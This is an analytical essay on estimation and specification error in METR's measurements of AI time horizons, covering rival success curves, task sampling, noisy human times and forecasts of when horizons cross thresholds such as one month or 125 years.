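| Amount of data | Standard deviation | Estimation risk | Specification risk | Actual error |
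|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 10 | 20.6 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 times as much | 5 | 10.3 | 1.7 | 12 |
| 11 times as much | 3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 12 |
| 100 times as much | 1 | 2.1 | 9.9 | 12 |

With the original sample, the split supports collecting more data. Doing so reduces estimation risk but makes the model no more accurate. Once the correct answer is outside the range, the two risks always add up to 12, so further data only move error from estimation risk to specification risk. With the right form, the model's mean would have moved towards 112 as the data came in. The first row could be the same in either case, so the analyst cannot tell from the split whether more data will make the model more accurate.

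Bignozzi and Tsanakas ran simulations that show both possibilities. They generated artificial losses from a known distribution, so they knew how much capital a bank really needed. They gave three candidate distributions equal prior probabilities and updated these with the simulated data. With 10 observations, the probabilities usually stayed close to equal. When the losses came from the lognormal distribution, one of the candidates, its average probability was 33% after 10 observations and only 41% after 140. When they came from the inverse gamma, another candidate, its average probability rose from 36% to 61%.

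In a third simulation, the losses came from a Weibull distribution, which was not among the candidates. The probability of the nearest candidate, a gamma distribution, rose from 46% to more than 98%. A bank that used whichever candidate had the highest probability could safely have held about 7.6% less capital with 10 observations, and 8.9% less with 150. The extra data made the analyst nearly certain of a wrong model and slightly increased the error. In this case the bank held too much capital, but it could have held too little if the true distribution had had heavier tails than any of the candidates.

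The reply is therefore right that high estimation risk is a reason to expect more data to narrow the range. An evaluator can learn whether the projection also becomes more accurate only by refitting the curve as new outcomes arrive. If the curve has the right form, errors should tend to shrink along with the range, so that 11 times as much data would reduce a typical error to about 30% of its original size. If the range narrows but the errors don't shrink, the evaluator should suspect that the curve has the wrong form.

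## Both errors in measuring one AI system today

Projections of time horizons start from measurements that already contain both errors. METR fits a curve relating an AI system's success to task length and reads the system's horizon off that curve. The fit depends on which tasks METR happened to include, which causes estimation error. METR also has to assume a shape for the curve, and this assumption introduces specification error.

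### Many attempts, few tasks

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) reviews METR's own methods. METR's current suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest task takes a human one second, and the longest takes between 20 and 30 hours. An AI system typically attempts each task eight times. For each system separately, METR finds the horizon h and the slope β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Each task in a family of n tasks has a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a family of one, rather than 16 times.

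Eight attempts at 228 tasks give about 1,800 results, but attempts at the same task mostly turn out alike. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts at the same task would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. If two attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.5, eight attempts would give less information than two independent ones. A bootstrap that resampled only the attempts would therefore give a much too narrow range, which is why METR also resamples families and tasks.

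The resulting 95% intervals have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction and are wider for recent AI systems. When Claude Opus 4.5 had a measured horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, METR (2026) warned in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

A change of tasks in January 2026 showed how much the sample affects the estimates. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 AI systems again. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. One version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below its earlier interval of 4 to 16 minutes. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this had a smaller effect. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, the quantity it was estimating also changed a little,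 and not all of the movement is sampling error.

A few tasks can change a measured horizon a lot. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon METR had measured, 11 hours 59 minutes. About 15% of the tasks are public, so METR checked how the horizons would change without them. Most changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.5 had succeeded at most half the time on four of them, while Opus 4.6 succeeded on 86% to 100% of its attempts at those four. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised these tasks. METR concluded that the drop probably just shows how much a few tasks matter. If so, the drop is an example of estimation error.

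### Eleven other ways to fit the results

METR then fitted Opus 4.6's results in eleven other ways. Some kept the logistic curve but changed how it was fitted. Others used a different S-shaped curve or a method that assumes almost no shape, such as a rolling average. Among the reasonable alternatives, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about two. Most lowered the 50% horizon, and many raised the 80% horizon.

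Much of the disagreement comes from very easy tasks. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on them, but AI systems occasionally fail. In this kind of fit, the penalty for a failure is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of failure. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% has a penalty of 6.9, ten times the penalty when the predicted rate is 50%. A shallower curve reduces these large penalties, but it also falls to 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the 50% horizon.

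METR demonstrated the effect by altering the results of Opus 4.6 so that every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes succeeded. Although the altered results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Better performance on short tasks should not lower the estimate for long ones, so the curve has the wrong form.

A mistake in METR's calculation had made the curves shallower still. Until March 3, 2026, the fit included a penalty on steep slopes. Such penalties, known as regularisation, are often used to stabilise estimates, but this one pulled every slope towards zero for no good reason. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20%. METR had originally estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval of six to nearly 98 hours, as Aigazine reported. The bootstrap could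 not reveal the mistake because it repeated the same faulty fit on each sample.

METR compared the curves using cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit. For each AI system and each family of tasks, it refitted the curve without that system's attempts at that family, then predicted the results of those attempts. It left out whole families because tasks within a family can be so alike that the results on one reveal the results on another.

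The best predictions came from a logistic curve with a single slope shared by all the AI systems. The true slopes probably differ somewhat, so this curve has some specification error. But estimating a separate slope for each system adds more estimation error than the specification error it removes. The choice between simple and flexible models of option prices depended on the same trade-off.

For Opus 4.6, METR's figures later in the review imply a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes with the shared slope, compared with 12 hours with a separate one. But the cross-validation scores are averages over many AI systems and tasks, so they do not prove that the shared slope is better for Opus 4.6.

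### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Most of these curves still assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. The simpler of their two models is

log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of success to the probability of failure. α is the AI system's ability, and t is again the human time. The function f, which converts human time into difficulty, is a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces. It can bend but never decreases. All 26 systems share the same f and the same β. METR had also tried a spline, but fitted it separately to each system. Nguyen and Fithian think this is probably why it did not beat the shared-slope logistic curve.

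The other model comes from item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate both students' abilities and the difficulty of questions. It gives every task its own difficulty, scattered around the value that f predicts, and lets tasks in the same family be harder or easier together. It also accounts for the similarity between repeated attempts.

In both models, f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. So on average, METR's 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than its 2-minute tasks. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

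A flat stretch also magnifies estimation error. In the spline model, the 50% horizon is the task length at which f equals α/β. Suppose f rises by one unit per doubling of task length in the steep part and by 0.2 in the flat part. An error of half a unit in α/β then changes the horizon by half a doubling (a factor of 1.4) in the steep part, but by two and a half doublings (a factor of nearly six) in the flat part.

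Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on families left out of the fit, using four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks. Both models scored better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 combinations, and that curve scored better than METR's standard method on 11. For most individual AI systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling the systems.

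The gains were largest for AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. If the new curves are right, specification error in those cases was larger than METR's allowance for estimation error.

The two new curves and the shared-slope logistic curve nearly coincide for the strongest AI systems. Their agreement is weak evidence that the curve's shape doesn't matter for these systems, because all three assume a shared slope, and for Opus 4.6 the shared slope alone lowers the horizon by about 30%.

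Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with the ability estimates from their item-response model. After rescaling, the two series were almost identical, and METR's horizons were closer to these ability estimates than to the model's own time horizons. METR's horizons may therefore be a good measure of AI systems' ability at this kind of task, even where they are a poor measure of the task length a system can handle.

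### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

The 80% horizon depends more on the choice of statistical model than the 50% horizon does. METR's two-parameter curve cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. If an AI system gets better at tasks it usually fails, the curve becomes shallower and the measured 80% horizon can fall. METR would prefer a more flexible curve for measuring the 80% horizon, but has too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters.

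Moss (2026) pointed out in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that "80% success" also has two meanings. A "typical" 80% horizon is the task length at which an AI system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. A "marginal" 80% horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length.

Suppose an AI system has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of average difficulty for its length. Half the tasks of that length are easier, and the system has a 97% chance on each. The other half are harder by the same amount on the log-odds scale, and it has a 35% chance on each. Its chance on a random task of that length is therefore only 66%, so its marginal 80% horizon must be shorter. If the system instead has a 50% chance on the average task, the same spread gives chances of 88% and 12%, which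 average to 50%, so the two definitions agree for the 50% horizon.

Moss estimated that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. With that much variation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's published figure was 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR was reporting roughly the typical horizon, and so overstated what AI systems can do at 80% reliability by about a factor of ten.

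A METR researcher replied that the method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to results from both hard and easy tasks of each length, so the variation in difficulty already makes the curve shallower. Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong.

The reply did not explain why the figures differed so much. For an AI system that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's typical horizon was about 110 minutes, METR's figure was 42 minutes, and Moss's marginal horizon was 5 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that also used the marginal definition, and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

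The statistician's explanation was that Moss had not separated tasks that people had completed from tasks whose length was only estimated. Errors in the estimates would then look like differences in difficulty and lower the marginal horizon. Moss thought this plausible. The claim of a tenfold overstatement therefore has little support, but the exchange shows how uncertain 80% horizons are, since two analyses that used the same definition and similar data differed by more than a factor of ten.

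### Uncertain human times

METR's standard method treats the time a human needs for each task as exact. METR found that 80% of individual human attempts were within about a factor of three of its best estimate of the true time, and that 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four. The longest tasks depend most on expert estimates. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

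*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. If that is the width on a logarithmic scale, an uncertainty of a factor of two becomes a factor of about 2.2. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but this corrects for bias, not noise.

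Noise in the human times can also bias the horizons. The longest tasks on METR's list probably include many with overestimated lengths, because overestimating a task's length moves it toward the top. An AI system that solves these tasks appears to have a longer horizon than it really has.

METR estimated this bias by adding artificial noise to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. With METR's standard curve, the correction lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers this correction very uncertain. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%.

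The correction also brought the rival curves closer together. Four of them gave corrected horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, whereas METR's percentages imply a range of about 8 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours before the correction. Some of the apparent disagreement about the shape of the curve therefore came from errors in the human times, and an analyst who attributed the whole gap to specification error in the success curve would have been partly wrong.

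### Which error is larger

For Claude Opus 4.6, the range from task sampling is much wider than the differences between curves. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the system's 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The table shows this interval alongside METR's other results for the same system. METR did not do the conversion to doublings.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | Change in doublings |
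|---|---|---|
| None (standard curve, all tasks) | 12 hours | 0 |
| Different sample of tasks (95% interval) | 5.3 to 66 hours | −1.2 to +2.5 |
| Another reasonable curve | as low as 8 hours | −0.6 |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | −0.7 |
| Correction for noisy human times | 7.6 hours | −0.7 |

In Kerkhof and colleagues' split, which starts from the worst plausible figure, nearly all of the risk on these figures would be estimation risk. For safety, the worst case is a long horizon, since it means the AI system is more capable than measured. The interval from task sampling extends to 66 hours, while the rival curves mostly give shorter horizons. A full calculation would also bootstrap each rival curve and compare the upper ends of the intervals.

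At the lower end, specification error matters more, because several corrections lower the estimate and can add up. Each change in the table alone keeps the estimate within the 95% interval. But with private tasks only, a correction for noise and one of the rival curves, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 falls to 5 hours 9 minutes, just below the interval. Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that for AI systems with horizons of a few minutes, specification error can be larger than estimation error even without combining corrections.

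### Near the longest tasks

Both errors grow as AI systems approach the upper end of the task range. To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the system solves about half the time, and it has few long tasks. Cotra counted 19 software-engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

By a rough calculation, 19 tasks are barely enough to distinguish a system with a 12-hour horizon from one with a 66-hour horizon. If success rates fall with task length as METR's 50% and 80% figures for Opus 4.6 imply, the first system would solve about 46% of 16-hour tasks and the second about 70%. With 19 independent tasks, the margin of error on the observed success rate is about 22 percentage points in each direction, nearly as large as the difference between the two systems. The upper end of the interval is especially uncertain because the suite has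 no tasks longer than 30 hours, where the systems' success rates would differ more. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

The missing tasks also make the result depend more on the curve's assumed shape. For a weaker AI system, tasks on both sides of the horizon constrain the curve. For a system near the end of the range, the upper part of the curve depends mostly on the assumed shape and on how the system did on shorter tasks. That is why altering the results on short tasks substantially lowered the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6. Similarly, METR found that noise in the human times had little effect on 50% horizons for AI systems before Opus 4.5.

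Adding longer tasks reduces the estimation error. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026 and more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

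Longer tasks may also introduce new specification error. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with human time as it does in the current range. Beyond 30 hours, difficulty could level off again, so that a small gain in ability would greatly increase the measured horizon, or it could rise steeply, so that a large gain would barely change it.

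## Both errors in projecting capability forward

A factor-of-two error in measuring today's time horizon moves the projected date of crossing a threshold by only one doubling time, but the choice of growth curve can move it by years. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss compared four curves on the same data and published enough figures to separate the uncertainty within each curve from the disagreement between them.

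### Four curves for one record

Moss replaced METR's two separate fits, one for the horizons and one for the trend, with a single Bayesian item-response model, so that uncertainty about each system's ability carries over into the growth curve. In this model, task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, with random variation between tasks. Ability follows a curve over release dates, with random variation between systems because two systems released on the same day can differ in ability.

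Moss tried four shapes for that last curve and kept the rest of the model the same. A straight line means that the horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic curve allows growth to accelerate. A power law raises time to an estimated exponent. An exponent of 1 gives the straight line, a higher one gives accelerating growth, and a lower one gives slowing growth. The saturating curve is S-shaped and levels off at a maximum ability.

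The data came from METR's suite of 228 tasks, and the newest AI system was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. These are the crossing dates at 50% success, with 95% intervals from the posterior:

| Growth curve | One-month horizon | 95% interval | 125-year horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
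| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | – | almost never | – |

Moss associates the 125-year threshold with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that tries to predict when AI systems will fully automate coding. This threshold is 1,500 times the one-month threshold, or about 10.6 doublings beyond it. Under the linear curve, those doublings take 46 months, or about 4.4 months each, which agrees with the doubling time of 4.3 months that Moss estimated directly (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). Under the quadratic curve, they take 25 months, an average of 2.4 months each. The gap between the two curves therefore grows from 10 months at the first threshold to 31 months at the second.

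Moss compared the fits using a score that measures how well each curve predicts a result when fitted to all the others. The four curves' scores differed by at most about six points, and their average squared errors were almost identical. Moss concluded that the data were not enough to distinguish exponential growth from faster growth. The test is lenient, though, because it leaves out one result at a time and keeps the same AI system's other results. A curve can predict those single missing results well and still be badly wrong about systems that come after the last one in the data.

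A METR researcher objected that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that over the whole period the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would do best. Moss refitted the curves to all the available systems, and the scores were even closer, within about three points. The older systems also produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well. Moss thought systems that old were of little use for forecasting anyway.

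The data did inform the power law's exponent, which came out above 1, so Moss found no support for slowing growth, at least with that curve. Moss also tried a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The posterior distribution of that date was practically the same as the prior, so the data added almost nothing to the estimate.

### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance divides the uncertainty about a crossing date into two parts:

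total variance = average variance within the curves + variance between their means

The first part is estimation error. The second is the disagreement between rival curves, which stands in for specification error. The calculation below uses Moss's dates but is not Moss's own. It gives equal weight to the three curves that cross the thresholds. Each curve's standard deviation is estimated as the width of its 95% interval divided by 3.92, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Dates are in months after January 2027.

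| | Linear | Quadratic | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month: mean date | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| One month: interval width | 14 | 19 | 20 |
| One month: variance | 12.8 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| 125 years: mean date | 66 | 35 | 41 |
| 125 years: interval width | 28 | 44 | 49 |
| 125 years: variance | 51 | 126 | 156 |

For the one-month horizon, the three variances average 20.8. The three means average 14, which is March 2028, and they lie 6, −4 and −2 months from it. The variance between them is therefore

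(6² + 4² + 2²) / 3 = 18.7

The total variance is 39.4, of which disagreement between curves makes up 18.7, or 47%. For the 125-year horizon, the average variance within curves is 111 and the variance between their means is 180, so disagreement between curves makes up 62% of the total.

The total standard deviation is 6.3 months for the nearer threshold and 17.1 months for the further one. If the analyst knew which of the three curves was right, those figures would fall to about 4.6 and 10.5 months. Knowing the right curve would thus help most with distant thresholds, but both dates would remain quite uncertain.

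Some of the approximations hardly matter. Moss gives dates only to the nearest month, and rounding the means could shift the 47% by about five percentage points and the 62% by less than two. The intervals also extend further after the mean than before it. The quadratic curve's interval for 125 years runs from 17 months before its mean to 27 months after. For a lognormal distribution with that much skew, dividing the width by 3.92 gives a standard deviation only one or two percent too small.

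The choice of curves and weights can matter a great deal:

| Assumptions | Between-curve share, one month | Between-curve share, 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Three curves, equal weights | 47% | 62% |
| Half the weight on linear, a quarter on each of the others | 53% | 68% |
| Linear and quadratic only | 58% | 73% |
| Quadratic and power law only | 4% | 6% |
| Three curves, equal weights, intervals 14% wider | 41% | 56% |

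The fourth row describes an analyst who is sure that growth is accelerating. Moss gives such an example, with half the weight on each of the two accelerating curves and none on the straight line. The choice of curve seems almost irrelevant to that analyst because the two curves nearly agree. A small between-curve share can therefore come from a narrow list of curves just as easily as from good evidence about the shape.

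The last row adjusts for Moss's warning that the intervals are too narrow because the model treats human completion times as exact. The 14% is ErnestScribbler's figure for individual horizons. Intervals for crossing dates may widen by a different amount, so the row gives only a rough idea of the effect's size.

The table omits the saturating curve because that curve almost never reaches the threshold, and a date cannot be averaged with "never". An analyst who gives the curve a one-in-four chance could report a probability of about 75% that the horizon ever reaches one month, then split the variance only for the cases in which it does. Omitting the curve is the cautious choice for planning safeguards, but it leaves out of the split what may be the largest disagreement, over whether AI systems will reach the threshold at all.

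At 80% success, the projected date depends on how the threshold is defined as well as on the curve. The linear curve reaches the one-month threshold in February 2029 if the horizon refers to tasks of average difficulty for their length, and in October 2030 if it refers to randomly chosen tasks. This 20-month gap is larger than the 12-month gap between the linear and quadratic curves under the first definition. It arises because Moss's two 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 21 minutes and 0.8 minutes, are 4.7 doublings apart, which takes about 20 months at 4.3 months per doubling. The gap between definitions is also 20 months at the 125-year threshold, where the linear and quadratic curves are 34 months apart. If errors in the estimated human times have made Moss's lower horizon too low, both 20-month gaps are too wide.

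### A forecast of a plateau

Moss's saturating curve puts the ceiling on ability. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, put it on the time horizon itself. They took the 15 AI systems that had led the field on METR's measure, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted

horizon = γ σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for success rates, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set the curve's steepness and the position of its midpoint. The midpoint is the inflection point, where growth starts to slow. METR had tried an S-curve in its original study and found an inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues found one in the past, on June 6, 2025.

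They also proposed a reason to expect a plateau. In their account, AI systems improved at first because developers used more data and larger networks, until the cost became prohibitive. Growth continued because developers began to train the systems to reason step by step, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Their second model gives each source of progress its own S-curve:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

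The reasoning term is zero for systems without reasoning training. Because the parts are multiplied together, a new one can sustain overall growth after an older one has levelled off. The fitted inflection points were November 21, 2024, for base ability and June 6, 2026, for reasoning. After that, the model predicts a plateau unless another advance of similar size occurs. Until about July 3, 2026, its projections were close to those of METR's exponential curve.

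Ge and colleagues prove a simplified version of this argument for a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The logarithm of each S-curve rises at a constant rate early on, then ever more slowly. With two equal components, the product first grows at twice the early rate of one component, then at about that rate, then at close to zero. A rough straight line on METR's logarithmic chart could be a series of such slowdowns. Growth can only slow in the simplified version, but it can also speed up for a while in the fitted model, because the reasoning term begins at zero for older systems and then grows.

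The evidence for the plateau came from how well the curves matched the data used to fit them. Ge and colleagues report mean squared errors, and their square roots give a typical miss in minutes:

| Curve | Typical miss |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, S-curves | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, flexible splines | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, exponentials | 54 minutes |

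The ranking partly reflects how each curve was fitted. METR's exponential is the last curve in the table with γ₂ set to zero, so the last curve could not have fitted worse if both had been fitted in the same way. Its typical miss is three times as large because METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve to the horizon in minutes and the two-part models to successes and failures on individual tasks.

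Measuring misses in minutes also favours curves that match the latest systems. A one-minute miss counts the same for GPT-5, whose horizon was over two hours, as for a system whose horizon was a few seconds. On a logarithmic scale, the second error is far larger. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and that their two-part models have more parameters. They say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. They also ask others to check later which curve did better.

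Ge and colleagues do not state the ceiling of the single S-curve, but their figures put an upper limit on it. The curve's mean squared error across 15 systems is 27.4, so no single system can be more than about 20 minutes from it. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes, which means the curve was at most 157 minutes high when GPT-5 came out. That was two months after the inflection point, where an S-curve is at half its ceiling. The ceiling is therefore at most 315 minutes, or just over five hours. METR's larger suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the ceiling rises in proportion, it is at most about eight hours.

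Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours in the month Ge and colleagues posted their paper. The 95% interval Cotra gives for the system begins at 5.3 hours, so that measurement alone does not refute the forecast. By November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public AI systems, on new and harder tasks. The tasks changed, so the comparison is inexact, but 27 hours is more than three times the highest ceiling the single S-curve allows.

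The two-part model does somewhat better. At its second inflection point, in June 2026, the reasoning term is at half its maximum, so the ceiling is roughly twice the June 2026 horizon. If METR's exponential passes near GPT-5 and doubles every seven months, it gives a horizon of about six hours for that date, and the two-part model should give about the same. That implies a ceiling of around 12 hours, or 19 on the larger suite. The latest measurements exceed this ceiling too, but the difference between task suites could plausibly account for an even larger gap.

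The ordinary exponential came closer but was also too low. Cotra started from Claude Opus 4.5, which then had a horizon of about five hours, applied the average growth rate from 2019 to 2025, and got a little under 20 hours for the end of 2026. She set her own median forecast higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. Nguyen and Fithian, whose data run to May 2026, criticise how METR estimates horizons but do not dispute that the horizons had grown exponentially.

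An argument about components can predict slower growth rather than a plateau. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the time horizon's growth of about tenfold a year will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing budget. Reinforcement learning, the main way developers teach AI systems to reason, trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. While it uses a small share of the budget, developers can increase it much faster than the budget itself. Once its share is sizable, the two have to grow together. On this view, the horizon's growth would return to roughly its earlier rate of threefold a year.

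### Turning a shape into a parameter

The S-curve's failure could be a specification error or an estimation error. A critic could say that Ge and colleagues chose the wrong shape. Ge and colleagues could answer that they chose the right shape but estimated the ceiling too low, since an S-curve with a higher ceiling and a later inflection point would also fit the new measurements.

The five-point example had the same ambiguity, because the straight line was a special case of the curve with a squared term. Statisticians call such models nested. The straight line is also a special case of Moss's power law. A mistake about acceleration is therefore a specification error for an analyst who uses only the line and an estimation error for one who uses the power law, even if both give the same crossing date.

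*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, expresses the choice of growth curve as one parameter, d, which sets how much harder each doubling of the coding time horizon is than the one before. When d is 1, every doubling is equally hard and growth is exponential, apart from other influences. Below 1, each doubling is easier than the last and growth is faster than exponential. Above 1, growth is slower. With the model's default settings, moving d from 0.92 to 1 shifts the predicted arrival of superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work) from July 2034 to after 2045. With another set of parameters, moving d from 0.85 to 1 shifts the date from December 2027 to November 2034.

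A simplified calculation shows why so small a change has such a large effect. Suppose each doubling takes d times as long as the previous one, and the first takes T. The time for n doublings is then

T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

or nT if d is exactly 1. Take T as 4.3 months. Sixteen doublings lead from a horizon of about four hours to one of 125 years.

| d | First 4 doublings | All 16 doublings | Infinite horizon after |
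|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months | 69 months | never |
| 0.92 | 15 months | 40 months | 54 months |
| 0.85 | 14 months | 27 months | 29 months |

The project's full model is more complicated, because AI systems in it speed up research as they improve. But the table shows that early data do little to distinguish the two values of d. After 17 months, growth has produced four doublings with d at 1 and 4.6 with d at 0.92, so the second horizon is about 1.5 times as long. METR's uncertainty about a single AI system has usually been a factor of two in each direction, so detecting the difference would require measuring several systems. By the end of the table, the two projections are 29 months apart.

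Since the record settles so little, the case for a value below 1 depends mainly on an argument about what horizons mean. If AI systems can one day complete every task that people can, of any length, with at least 80% reliability, their 80% horizon will be infinite. A horizon that grows exponentially is always finite, so if that happens, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential.

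One objection is that long tasks tend to be harder than short ones and also have more steps, each of which is a chance for a mistake that the AI system cannot undo. Suppose the system makes such mistakes at a constant rate of ε per hour of human work. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then e^(−εt), and its 50% horizon is 0.69/ε. The horizon is finite as long as ε is above zero, however capable the system is, and each doubling requires halving ε. A very capable system might eventually handle tasks of any length if difficulty is the main obstacle, but if mistakes are the main obstacle, there is no particular reason for doublings to get easier.

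METR's tasks cannot separate the two explanations well, because the longest tasks have more steps and are also harder. The objection also depends on the rate of unrecoverable mistakes staying constant over a task, which it need not do. People make errors at every stage of long projects but still finish many of those projects, because they notice and fix the errors. An AI system that got better at checking its work could improve more on long tasks than on short ones.

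### Whether the boundary is a convention

An analyst can move the boundary between specification error and estimation error at will for any list of known curves. For example, the analyst can define a new model as w times a straight line plus (1 − w) times a quadratic curve. Choosing between the curves then means estimating w, so the specification error has become estimation error even though nobody has learned anything about AI systems.

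This happens in Moss's figures. The power law's interval for the one-month horizon runs from May 2027 to January 2029, which includes the mean dates of the linear and quadratic curves. Its interval for the 125-year horizon also includes the other two curves' mean dates for that horizon. An analyst who reported only the power law would attribute all the uncertainty to estimation, whereas one who used all three curves would attribute 47% or 62% of it to the choice of curve.

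The two analysts would also disagree about the total. For the one-month horizon, the standard deviation is 5.1 months with the power law alone and 6.3 months with the three curves together. For the 125-year horizon, the figures are 12.5 and 17.1 months. The power law allows for the straight line, but its exponent was estimated above 1, so its posterior gives slow growth less weight than the one-third that the straight line has in the mixture. Neither weighting is obviously correct. Cont objected to averaging models because few people have a considered view of how probable each one is. Making the shape a parameter does not remove that difficulty, because the analyst still has to choose a prior for the exponent, or for d, in place of the model weights.

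Labels aside, there is still a real difference between uncertainty that the data have reduced and uncertainty that comes almost unchanged from the prior. The data narrowed the doubling time under the linear curve to between 3.7 and 5.1 months, and further systems should narrow it more. The date of an infinite horizon is an example of the second kind. It is a parameter, so any error in it is formally an estimation error, but fitting the curve left the analyst with the same beliefs about it as before. The parameter d poses much the same problem, because any value below 1 implies an infinite horizon at some finite date.

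An analyst can check whether the data informed each parameter by plotting its prior and posterior together. If the two coincide, the width of the interval reflects the analyst's assumptions, whether it is labeled estimation error or specification error. In an evaluation report, this comparison would be more informative than the split between the two errors, because it doesn't depend on whether the analyst represented the curve's shape as a list of candidate curves or as a numerical parameter.

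A parameter can only cover shapes that somebody has thought of, however, and the AI Futures Project recently had reason to wonder whether its model covered enough. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI, and took this to mean that AI had sped progress up by a factor of 1.7. Each forecaster sets their own ranges for the model's many uncertain parameters. Less than three months earlier, even the forecaster with the most aggressive ranges had given such a speed-up a probability below 4%. But METR's estimate is a judgement, and METR would not have been surprised by anything between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate.

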